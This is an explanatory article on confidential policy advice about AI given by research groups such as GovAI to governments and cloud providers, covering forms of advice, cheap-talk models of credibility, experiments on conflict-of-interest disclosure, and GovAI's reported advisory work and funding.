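# Confidential policy advice on AI: how research groups inform governments and cloud providers

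## What confidential policy advice is, who asks for it and how it becomes known

Confidential policy advice on artificial intelligence (AI) is analysis that an outside group gives privately to a government or company to help it decide what to do about AI. Most of these groups are independent research organisations (non-profit institutes, think tanks and university centres), though how independent they are in practice depends on their funding and ties. They advise ministries, regulators, international bodies and compute providers, which are companies, usually cloud companies, that rent out the computing power for training and running AI models.

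The basic form is the confidential policy memo, a short written analysis sent to a decision-maker and not published at the time. A minister's office might ask whether a proposed reporting rule would cover the right AI developers. A cloud company might ask how to spot a customer using a shell company to hide its identity. Not all policy memos are confidential. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, includes some in its public online catalogue, *Research and News*.

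### The forms of advice

An oral briefing can cover the same material as a memo but leaves less of a written record. Draft text is wording for a law, order or rule that someone outside the issuing body supplies. Reporters have linked RAND, a US policy institute, to the wording of the 2023 US executive order on AI. A secondment is a temporary posting of an outside organisation's employee inside a government or international body, where the secondee's advice is absorbed into the host's own documents. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, lists such postings to a UK ministry and the OECD.

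Closed roundtables often run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. A client who commissions a report may publish only part of it or redact passages before release. Responses to a request for information, a government's public call for written evidence, are more open. Governments normally publish them, and IAPS lists its own responses, including those to the US Department of Defense and the US standards agency, NIST.

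Someone who wants to keep advice private can conceal its existence, its authorship, its content or the evidence behind it. A leak or a lawsuit can reveal any of these.

| Form | Existence public? | Authorship public? | Content public? | Evidence public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential policy memo | Rarely | Rarely | No | No |
| Oral briefing | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Draft text | Rarely | Rarely | The final wording, but not the outsider's share in it | Rarely |
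| Secondment | Often | Often the organisation, less often the person | No | No |
| Closed roundtable | Often | The hosts, but not who said what | Sometimes a summary | Rarely |
| Commissioned report with a restricted part | Usually | Usually | In part | In part or not at all |
| Answer to a request for information | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from redactions | As far as the answer cites it |

Secrecy is most complete when it covers a document's existence, because nobody can ask for a document they have never heard of. Even when someone does ask, US agencies can refuse to confirm or deny that the document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) defends this practice where merely confirming that a document exists would reveal what secrecy legitimately protects, provided that the public has debated the permitted grounds and that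 procedural checks exist.

A dispute at Microsoft shows that some of the four can be public while others stay confidential. In May 2025, after employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of its products, the company announced that it had carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm for more fact-finding. This made the existence of the advice public, but the company did not name the firm or release its report, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. That August, The Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft ordered a second review, and its *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) named the law firm in charge, Covington & Burling, but not the consultancy giving it technical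 help.

Microsoft later released an account of the work, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. The review found evidence for parts of The Guardian's reporting, but The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. The public may therefore not see the evidence an adviser used, and that evidence may itself leave out something important. Covington is a law firm, not a research organisation, but a think tank working from a client's files would be in the same position.

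### Why ask outsiders, and why in private

Governments ask mainly because they lack expert staff. GovAI describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce" and reports a growing number of requests for expert input, both from those bodies and from AI companies writing their safety policies. GovAI exists to fill that gap, so it has an interest in reporting demand, but the shortage is plausible. An official with a week to comment on a technical threshold has no time to commission a study but can call someone who has already written one.

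Compute providers know their own systems better than any think tank does, but researchers have proposed that they also verify customers, keep records for regulators and act against rule-breakers. Those jobs raise questions of law and foreign policy that engineers do not usually handle. A company may also want the answer to come from someone outside the company. Microsoft said it chose Covington partly for the firm's experience with independent investigations.

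Trade secrets are the most obvious reason to keep advice confidential. To advise a cloud company on detecting misuse, an adviser has to know what the company can see of its customers' activity, which competitors would also like to know. But if the advice stays private, other experts can't check whether the adviser understood the system.

Security is a similar reason for keeping advice confidential, but with higher stakes, since a precise account of how smugglers evade chip controls is also a guide for smugglers. A published memo in IAPS's catalogue urges Congress to set up an early warning system for AI-enabled threats, so that defenders have time to respond before news of a dangerous capability gets out. This is a fairly persuasive argument for temporary secrecy. However, a few dangerous paragraphs can keep a whole document confidential, including policy reasoning that would be harmless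 to publish.

When speed matters, a private memo has an advantage over a publication because it skips editing, review and public argument. But the people whom the decision will affect can't reply to it, and they might have known something the adviser did not. The political theorist Ferejohn makes the general point in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk* that effective policy sometimes has to come from closed sessions among experts, but that these sessions can abuse the interests of those outside.

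Confidentiality also protects the adviser's future access, because officials will probably consult an organisation less if it publishes what they asked in confidence. This reason serves the adviser at least as much as the public. The harm it causes is the hardest to repair later, because without a record nobody can establish who shaped a decision or whether the adviser's funders had a stake in it. The wish to keep access also gives the adviser a motive to tell officials what they want to hear.

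### Candour and the closed room

Defenders of confidential advice argue mainly that it makes advisers more candid. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the US Supreme Court accepted that people who expect their remarks to become public will worry about appearances and their own interests, and that this harms decisions. Frederick Anderson, a lawyer who had served on US National Academy of Sciences panels for 30 years, argued in *Improving Scientific Advice to Government* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2003) that confidential sessions let scientists abandon positions they have taken in public and give interest groups no audience to grandstand to. He also argued that too much exposure discourages good people from serving. He called his perceptions "impressionistic" and noted that nobody had collected data.

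Anderson was also defending a more accountable process than a confidential memo, which is discussed in private but neither refereed nor published. The Academy's panels met partly in private, but they published their reports, and independent referees could hold a report back until the panel had answered their criticisms. He recalled that this review had led panels to rewrite reports and change major conclusions.

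Better evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts survived in the archives, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for later meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) uses software to compare the language of the meetings before and after the change, with special attention to newer members, who still had more of a reputation to build.

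Greenspan was partly right. Meetings became more scripted and less interactive, and newer members interrupted less and used less dissenting language in the debate over strategy. But in the earlier discussion of the state of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, the newer members brought more figures and covered more topics. They also gained influence over what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain in preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of frankness. Central bankers are decision-makers, and five years is a long delay, so the result applies only loosely to a think tank's memo. It does suggest that privacy may make people somewhat less diligent as well as somewhat more honest.

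The political theorist Simone Chambers made the best-known scholarly case for closed deliberation in 2004. An audience usefully pushes speakers to offer reasons that sound public-spirited, but it also encourages what she called plebiscitary reasons, which are shallow or manipulative appeals to values that the speaker expects everyone to share. In a closed room, people can concede a point or try out an idea they may later drop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Madison similarly believed that if delegates to the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to stick to their positions.

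Chambers wrote that a closed group can ask itself whether a policy serves the public interest, but often cannot challenge its own reasoning as outsiders would. This is a bigger problem for a memo than for a committee, since a memo may have one author and one reader.

The main objection, which Pitseys raises in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, is that only the people in the room know whether secrecy improved the discussion, and they have an interest in believing that it did. Outsiders who try to check afterwards do not know where to look. Pitseys was an adviser in Belgium's constitutional talks of 2010 and 2011, and he concedes that the parties could not have found common ground without an understanding that they would read each proposal and then delete it.

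Discussion in the Belgian negotiations was not especially free either. Four of the eight parties initially favoured a nationwide electoral district and the other four never openly rejected it, yet the idea was dropped without discussion. One negotiator could defeat it by saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists. Pitseys's account is one participant's recollection of a negotiation between politicians, so it is weak evidence of how experts behave. His point about who judges does not depend on that recollection, and it applies fully to private advice.

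Some theorists respond by adding an outside check. *Secret Government* (2021) accepts closed deliberation among legislators only if there are external accountability mechanisms, and Jon Elster recommends secret committee work followed by open debate. A private memo that leads to a public draft rule would fit Elster's sequence if the public stage revealed the reasons for the rule as well as its wording.

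In *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2016) instead distinguishes between government outputs and inputs. He argues that governments should publish far more of their outputs, such as rules, findings and cost analyses, but be cautious about publishing inputs, by which he means who within government said what to whom. Advice from an outside organisation is an input, but it doesn't fit his definition neatly because it comes from outside government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a reply objecting that the same information can be an output one day and an input the next, and that the distinction would break down once officials applied it on their own behalf. This objection is close to the Belgian one.

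### Managing what the public sees

In *Science on Stage* (2000), Stephen Hilgartner, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, analyses expert advice as a kind of theatre. He compares three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication. In each case, the Academy controlled what it showed the public and what it kept private.

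In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, a summary for Times Higher Education, he explains that confidentiality hid disagreements that would have spoiled the appearance of unity and kept outsiders from using the committee's own arguments to build a rival account. It also disciplined the members, who had to speak with one voice. The Academy did, however, publish official descriptions of its closed deliberations, which it presented as impersonal procedure carried out by disinterested people. Critics attacked the advice by playing up uncertainty and alleging bias, and insiders sometimes leaked material to help them.

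Hilgartner concludes that open versus closed advice is a false choice. Some barrier to information always remains, and moving it changes who controls what outsiders see. For instance, if outsiders can watch a meeting, the sensitive conversation may move to the corridor.

His cases all concern bodies that meant to publish, so the theory fits a commissioned report better than a memo, which has no public performance. It fits best where organisations describe their private work in public. *Technical AI Governance*, a web page by the British AI safety group Apollo Research, says that the group supports governments and international organisations in regulating advanced AI, and then lists publications. Readers learn that there is a backstage, but little about which governments Apollo advised or what it told them.

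### How private advice comes to light

Self-descriptions like these are the most common source of knowledge about private advice. They are decent evidence that the advice was given, since the recipient could contradict a false claim, but much weaker evidence that it had influence. An official may have heard the same suggestion from several people, and an organisation that depends on donors has a strong incentive to mention the advice that worked.

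Records requests bring out material that nobody chose to release, but slowly and unevenly. In September 2026 the US government handed over 132 pages after Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested records about a secret federal framework for evaluating AI models and then sued. The AI commentator Marcus (2026) reported the release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and judged that it revealed the framework only "very partly". Requesters also have to know what to ask for. Protect Democracy knew that a framework existed, but few people know enough about a confidential memo to request it.

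Official inquiries can compel testimony, but someone must first consider the matter serious enough to open one. Leaks may provide the document itself and so show exactly what was in it. But they tend to come from people in a dispute, and reporters follow them up where there is a conflict to report, as The Guardian did with Azure. Governments sometimes publish advice themselves. The UK prime minister's office released a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), a government body, on 30 November 2026, the day after it was dated. Because this was official advice, the government could publish it without exposing an outside adviser.

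These routes produce an unrepresentative sample. It has too many successes, because advisers advertise them, and too many quarrels, because reporters pursue them. Memos that officials skimmed and forgot rarely appear, and neither does the routine, competent advice that may well make up most of the work. Nobody knows how many memos research groups send in a year, so nobody can work out how often they change a decision. Cases in which officials followed wrong advice would be the most worth studying, but they are probably the least likely to surface, since neither the adviser nor the official gains anything by bringing them up.

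## When private advice can be believed: two models from economics

An official without expert staff can't easily check what a private adviser says. The adviser may also want a slightly different outcome from the one a fully informed official would choose. Economists analyse this situation as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified by the listener. Two models of cheap talk apply directly to confidential advice. One is about how much a biased adviser can convey to a single listener, and the other is about what changes when a second listener hears the same message.

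### How much a biased adviser can convey

The basic model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Suppose an official has to decide how strict a reporting rule for AI developers should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level, s, depends on technical facts. An adviser knows s, while the official knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the official chooses strictness a, the official's loss is (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser's loss is (a − s − b)², where b is the adviser's bias, meaning how much stricter than s the adviser wants the rule to be. Both of them know b.

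If b is 0.05 and the official takes exact figures at face value, an adviser who knows that s is 0.40 will report 0.45 and get the rule they want. But the official knows about the bias and will subtract 0.05 from every report. The adviser will then add another 0.05 to compensate, and so on without end, so exact reports can't be credible.

Vague reports can be believed. If the only messages are "low", "medium" and "high", the adviser cannot exaggerate just a little. An adviser who wants a slightly stricter rule than "low" produces may find the rule from "medium" much too strict, and so will tell the truth. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning), the adviser in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains s. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a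 correct proof.

The widths of the intervals follow from the incentives on each side, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for MIT students, explains. An official who learns only that s lies between two cut-offs does best to choose the midpoint. An adviser whose s falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the message below it and the message above it, since otherwise an adviser just to one side would gain by switching. Call three neighbouring cut-offs x, y and z. The adviser at y wants the rule y + b, and is indifferent if this lies halfway between the midpoints (x + y)/2 and (y + z)/2. Rearranging gives

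z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which equals Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. Together they fill the scale, so this sum is 1. Because w has to be greater than zero, N distinct messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

In *Cheap Talk*, a set of Columbia University lecture notes, Dean (2017) reaches the same condition with the bias in the opposite direction.

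With b = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The lowest interval has width (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and the others are 0.33 and 0.53 wide.

| Message | What the official learns | Strictness the official chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | s is between 0 and 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | s is between 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | s is between 0.47 and 1 | 0.73 |

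"Low" is the most precise message because it goes against what the adviser wants. "High" is what the adviser would like the official to believe anyway, and it covers more than half the scale. Even so, the advice reduces the official's average loss from about 0.083 to 0.016.

With b = 1/4, the left side for two messages is exactly 1, which fails the test, and the interval for "low" would have no width. The official therefore learns nothing from an unverifiable memo and chooses 0.5 whatever the adviser writes, even though a bias of a quarter of the scale is large but hardly extreme.

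Precise advice is easier to believe when a question has only a few possible answers. Suppose the right level must be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An adviser with a bias of 0.125 or less can then be completely honest, because the next value up is at least as far from the level they prefer as the right one is. An official may therefore learn more by asking which of four named thresholds is right than by asking for a number.

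Officials can also lose by being suspicious. When b = 1/20, an official who let the adviser write the rule would lose at most b², or 0.0025, far less than the 0.016 lost by listening to three coarse messages. Even when b = 1/4, the loss would be at most 0.0625, against 0.083 for ignoring the adviser. This is one reason to accept an outsider's draft text. But the official has to know that the bias is small and promise not to edit the draft, because an adviser who expects cuts will pad it. According to Wolitzky, the best such promise in this model lets the adviser choose anything up to a ceiling of 1 − b, if b is below 1/2.

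A conversation can also convey slightly more than a memo. Wolitzky works through an example with b = 1/10, in which an adviser who sends a single message can reveal only whether s is above or below 0.3. In the conversation, the adviser first says whether s is above 0.2, and a lottery then decides whether they may say more. The risk of being cut off encourages advisers with a low s to admit it. The official's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300, an improvement too small to be a good reason for preferring briefings.

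None of this communication is guaranteed, because the model always has another equilibrium in which the official ignores the memo and the adviser, expecting this, writes nothing useful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the most informative equilibrium if they could choose before the adviser learned s.

### One adviser and two audiences

A private memo has one intended reader, while a published report reaches people who want different things. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) compares private and public advice using a simpler model. The world can be in one of two states, and each listener chooses between two actions, one suited to each state. The adviser gets a payoff from each listener's action, and these payoffs are added together.

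Suppose a research group has studied a weakness in how a cloud provider checks its customers. The weakness is either serious or minor, and only the group knows which. If it is serious, the regulator should issue an emergency rule, and the provider should suspend outside researchers' access to its systems during repairs. If it is minor, the regulator should leave the rules alone and the provider should keep access open. The group wants both the emergency rule and continued access in either case, but it wants the rule more if the weakness is serious and access more if it is minor.

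The numbers below are the group's gain when a listener acts on the truth rather than on the opposite claim.

| Listener acting on the truth | If the weakness is serious | If the weakness is minor |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | +3 | −1 |
| Cloud provider | −1 | +3 |
| Both, after a public report | +2 | +2 |

A listener can believe the group only if neither number in the relevant row is negative. Neither private memo meets this condition. The group would tell the regulator that the weakness was serious even if it was minor, and would tell the provider that it was minor even if it was serious, so both would ignore the memos. In public, a false alarm would gain the group 1 from the regulator but lose it 3 with the provider, while false reassurance would gain it 1 from the provider but lose it 3 with the regulator. The group does better by being honest in both states, so both listeners can believe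 the report. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

Publishing the report makes it more credible because the group is tempted to overstate the weakness to one listener and understate it to the other. If the group wanted both listeners to think the weakness was serious, publishing the report would not make it more credible.

The group might still refuse to publish. Suppose that, without information, the regulator would issue the emergency rule to be safe and the provider would leave access open. The group would then get 3 in either state by saying nothing, but only 2 by reporting honestly in public. Farrell and Gibbons point out that an adviser in this position may refuse to speak in public but still be willing to make meaningless statements in private. An offer of private advice may therefore be a bad sign, because the adviser is avoiding the setting in which others would have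 reason to believe them. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should infer from the choice of setting, which would take a richer model.

Advice that would be credible in private can also lose its credibility when given in public. Suppose now that the group and the regulator want the same thing, but losing access would severely damage the group's research.

| Listener acting on the truth | If the weakness is serious | If the weakness is minor |
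|---|---|---|
| Regulator | +1 | +1 |
| Cloud provider | −3 | +3 |
| Both, after a public report | −2 | +4 |

The regulator can believe a private memo, since the group has no reason to lie in it. But publicly admitting that the weakness is serious would lower the group's payoff from the provider by 3 and raise its payoff from the regulator by only 1. The group would therefore call the weakness minor whether or not it was serious, and nobody would learn anything. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that the same applies to treaty negotiations, where posturing might replace all the real content if every statement were public.

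The result reverses if losing access lowers the group's payoff by 0.5 instead of 3. The public total in the serious case is then +0.5, and both the provider and the regulator could believe the report. The case for confidentiality therefore depends on how much the adviser has at stake with people who don't hear the advice, and confidentiality may hide that stake.

Farrell and Gibbons prove that, in their model, an adviser who would be honest with each listener separately would also be honest with both together. However, McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a thesis at Central European University, found that with three types of adviser instead of two, private advice can sometimes convey information even when no public advice is credible.

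Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found that senders passed on more information in games where honest communication was an equilibrium than in games where it was not. Adding a second audience also changed communication between the sender and the first audience.

### What the models leave out

Real memos contain evidence as well as assertions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with another family of models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If a reader knows that the adviser has the data, leaving it out looks suspicious, so the adviser has a reason to include it. A confidential memo with its data attached may therefore avoid the credibility problem of cheap talk altogether, provided the recipient can check the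 data. But a ministry without its own experts may be unable to check it, and confidentiality prevents outside experts from doing so.

Farrell and Gibbons also deliberately leave out reputation, the possibility that an adviser tells the truth today in order to be believed later. *Multiple Advisors with Reputation* (Cho 2006) models two periods in which a decision-maker hears from two advisers. Each adviser may share the decision-maker's aims or be biased towards one recommendation, and the decision-maker forms beliefs about which is true of each. In government, advisers can build a reputation this way only if someone compares their old advice with later events. The official who received a confidential memo may have moved to another job by then, and the successor may not know the memo exists.

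Consulting several advisers can help. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which two advisers both tell the truth because the official responds to any disagreement with an action that both would hate. This equilibrium is fragile because an honest mistake by either adviser would trigger the punishment. Lu (2017) requires equilibria to survive small errors in what the advisers observe and finds that the advisers again convey only partial information. The official does best with advisers whose biases are small and opposite. Consulting several advisers helps more when a question has more than one dimension. If one group is biased about how strict a rule should be and another about who should enforce it, the official may be able to rely on each group for the part on which it is unbiased.

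Both models also assume that listeners know what the adviser wants. An official reading a memo may not know who funds its author or whether the author hopes to work for the company concerned. The usual remedy is to require advisers to disclose such conflicts of interest.

### Does disclosing a conflict help?

Disclosing an adviser's conflicts of interest would probably protect recipients from biased advice if everyone were perfectly rational. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) explains that recipients could discount the advice, and that advisers, expecting this, would have a reason to avoid conflicts. The best-known experiment, however, found that disclosure did not protect recipients.

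In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins with an adviser's help. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the design in full. The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that its value lay between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimate was high, and the experimenters told only half of these advisers' estimators about this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

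| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| From a high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| From a high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | Over $7 higher |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to offset this, so they earned less than without disclosure, and the advisers earned more. The disclosure revealed the direction of the bias but not its size. In the Crawford–Sobel model the official knows both, which makes correcting for the bias much easier.

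Cain and colleagues proposed two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the recipient to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, repeated the basic finding with people guessing the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. It also found good evidence for the second explanation, since participants judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. The evidence for the first was more mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back for fear of being ignored.

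People may also find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. Cain's dissertation reports a study in which 112 students answered factual questions, such as the size of the US population, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

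Disclosing a conflict of interest can also create social pressure to follow the advice. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, advisers recommended one of two prize lotteries, one worth on average more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if the recipient chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended it, 81% of recipients followed the advice if the adviser had disclosed this interest, compared with 52% if the adviser had not. Recipients said that they trusted the advice less after disclosure but felt uncomfortable refusing it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was weaker when an outside source revealed the conflict, when recipients had time to think, or when they could choose in private. A ministry could copy these conditions fairly easily by having someone other than the adviser report the adviser's funding,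 and by deciding after the meeting.

Disclosure can also hurt honest advisers. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 participants in which the advice was good but the adviser had to disclose a conflict of interest. The paper calls the harm to these advisers a "disclosure penalty".

Other researchers have found no harm from disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, a study from Netspar, a Dutch pensions research network, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed the conflicting results and argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically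 obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Much real bias is unintentional, and a research group that sincerely believes in its recommendation will show no signs of lying. Cain is defending a conclusion he helped to establish, but the point is good.

A second opinion seems to help, but only under narrow conditions. Recipients in the 2011 study who had advice from both a conflicted and an unconflicted adviser gave less weight to the conflicted one. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if recipients knew which adviser was conflicted, the conflicted advice was clearly biased, and both pieces of advice arrived together. An official who reads a confidential memo on its own has none of these advantages.

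These were mostly one-off tasks with small prizes, and an experienced official with time and staff might do better than a student looking at a jar. Public disclosure may also work by changing what advisers and their funders do, even if recipients respond badly to it. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reviews studies of US laws requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. The federal law had little effect on average payments and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

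## What one research group reports about its advice: the Centre for the Governance of AI

To allow for an adviser's bias, an official needs to know who pays the adviser, whom else they advise and where they may work next. GovAI answers some of these questions in its annual reports, which also describe how its advice reaches governments and AI companies. GovAI asks readers for donations in both its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and its 2025 report, and nearly everything in them is its own account of itself. Outsiders can check parts of that account against public documents, but they can't check most of what it says about private advice.

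### From a published paper to a private request

In the best-documented cases, the process starts with public research, and GovAI's work on safety frameworks is the clearest example. A safety framework sets out what level of risk from its systems an AI company would consider unacceptable and what the company will do to stay below that level. Leading companies promised to write them at a 2024 summit in Seoul. That year GovAI researchers published a rubric for grading the frameworks, and GovAI says it also gave some of the companies feedback on theirs. In November it held a conference on the frameworks with the UK AI Security Institute, with 100 participants and 51 accepted papers.

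In February 2025, GovAI hosted a closed reception in Paris, under the Chatham House Rule, on how outside experts could improve the frameworks. That year, its researchers also published a proposal for independent reviews of whether companies follow their frameworks. They gave companies more feedback and spoke to policymakers who wanted to understand the frameworks.

GovAI was therefore advising the companies that wrote the frameworks as well as officials who had to judge them. This helps, because an adviser who has discussed a framework with the company that wrote it will know which promises are hard to keep. But GovAI does not name the companies, so an official asking about a particular framework can't tell from the annual reports whether GovAI helped to improve it. An adviser who had helped to improve a framework might find it awkward to call it weak. This is the two-audience problem from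 Farrell and Gibbons's model. Nothing in either report suggests that GovAI told companies one thing and officials another, but only someone who heard both conversations could rule that out.

GovAI's work in Washington was easier to follow in 2025. It says it engaged with US policymakers on export promotion, how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, and the cost of building data centres. Its researchers published on all three subjects that year. One paper, by Amelia Michael, compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, which suggests that subsidies or business opportunities, rather than an inherent cost advantage, may explain why American companies want to build in the Emirates.

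An official whom GovAI briefed on data centres probably heard much the same argument as the one in the paper. Private advice of this kind does little to limit outside scrutiny, because other experts can read the paper and challenge its assumptions. But they can't see anything the adviser added during the briefing, such as advice on which policy to choose or how much confidence to place in a provisional estimate.

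### Advisers inside government

A secondment involves closer work with a decision-maker than a briefing does, because the adviser joins the staff of the body that makes the decision. GovAI reports that in 2024 members of its team worked on secondment at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the AI Security Institute, and that two others joined the Strategic Foresight Unit of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It reported more secondments in 2025, some part-time and some full-time.

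GovAI names the host bodies but not most of the secondees. An exception is Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, whose biography lists an earlier secondment to the UK Cabinet Office. The reports do not cover the secondees' tasks or who paid them. Even a full list of names would reveal little about the advice.

Anderljung also had GovAI's most prominent advisory role, as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, where he worked on the part about systemic risk. The code sets out how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Other GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the Act's scope through the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Another colleague, Alan Chan, began contributing in 2025 to a separate code on telling people when they are dealing with an AI system. He also published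 a paper on how the Act's rules on this might apply to AI agents.

These three kinds of work leave very different records. Anderljung held a public post and helped produce a public document, but an outsider can't easily separate his contribution from the others'. Chan's paper shows what he thought about the question, though he may have said something different in later meetings. The opinions given through the Joint Research Centre do not appear among GovAI's listed outputs, and GovAI describes their subject only as "questions around the AI Act's scope".

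People also leave GovAI to work permanently for the institutions it advises. Its main training programme is a three-month fellowship, which took 36 people in 2024. For 2025, the director's letter gives 74 fellows, while the chapter on training gives 81, which matches the 125% increase reported there. Fellows from 2024 went on to the UK technology department, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and Google DeepMind, among others. GovAI says that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. In 2025, people from its one-year visiting posts moved to the AI Security Institute and to Microsoft, which is a compute provider as well as an AI developer.

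This movement helps to relieve the shortage of expertise in government, but it also makes GovAI's report of growing requests for its advice harder to interpret. A former fellow who joins a ministry will naturally think of GovAI when a question comes up, so some of the growth may come from this network rather than from officials who compared several advisers and chose the best. GovAI does not say how many requests come from alumni. Researchers who hope to work for a company also have a reason to stay on good terms with it while advising on its safety framework, and a recipient of private advice would want to know about that interest.

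### Staff, spending and donors

GovAI became legally independent in 2024, when it left Effective Ventures, the charity that had been its fiscal sponsor, or legal and administrative home. It now consists of a US charity and a UK company that the charity controls. It roughly doubled its spending in 2025, partly because it moved its UK office from Oxford to London.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year, including visitors | 30 | 40 |
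| Total spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Share spent on staff, including fellows | About 60% | About 60% |
| Funders named | Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, The Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV | Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |
| Funders not named | "Several anonymous donors", and possibly others | Donors who gave through two online platforms |

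The 2024 list is explicitly incomplete, and GovAI describes the anonymous gifts as part of the "large donations" it received that year. The 2025 list mentions no anonymous donors, though there may have been some. Neither list includes the amount each funder gave. The amounts matter because GovAI wrote in its 2024 report that it relied on a "relatively small number of donors" and planned to hire a fundraiser to find more. Recipients of an organisation's advice should probably give a donor's views more thought if that donor pays for half of the organisation's work than if it pays for a twentieth.

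Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, discloses the amounts of nearly all the larger donations it receives. Its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, far more than any other listed donor has given. Epoch AI also says it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks.

According to the lists, GovAI and Epoch AI share two funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Sharing a funder does not make two groups agree, and Epoch AI says it makes no policy recommendations. But a second opinion helps most when the advisers have different biases, so an official who consults two groups with the same main donor may hear less varied views than expected.

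### What a reader can inspect

The 2024 report ends with a list headed "Policy Advice", which has five entries, each with a link to the full text. Four are comments on work by US agencies, three for the standards agency NIST and one for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The fifth analyses how customers can use export-controlled AI chips by renting them through the cloud, but its title does not name a recipient. GovAI notes that all five reflect the views of individual researchers, not the organisation.

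The list includes only publicly available advice. The private feedback to companies, the opinions on the AI Act and the secondees' work appear elsewhere in the report, in a sentence or two each. A hurried reader could easily take the heading to mean that the list is complete.

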